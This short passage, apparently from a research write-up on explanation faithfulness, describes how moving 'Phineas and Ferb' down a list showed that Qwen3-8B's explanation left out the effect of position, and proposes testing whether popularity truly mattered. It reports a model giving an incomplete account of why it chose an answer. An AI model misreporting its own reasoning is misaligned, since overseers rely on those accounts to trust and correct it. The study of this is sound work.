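If a cue reliably changes the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation is incomplete, however the cue affected the answer. Testing whether the stated reasons are also false requires varying those reasons. Moving *Phineas and Ferb* down the list showed that Qwen3-8B's explanation had left out the effect of position, but the show's popularity could still have mattered. Researchers could test this by putting an obscure show first. The stated reason would be partly true if the model picked the obscure show less often than it had picked *Phineas and Ferb* in that position,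 but popularity would not be the reason if it picked both equally often.
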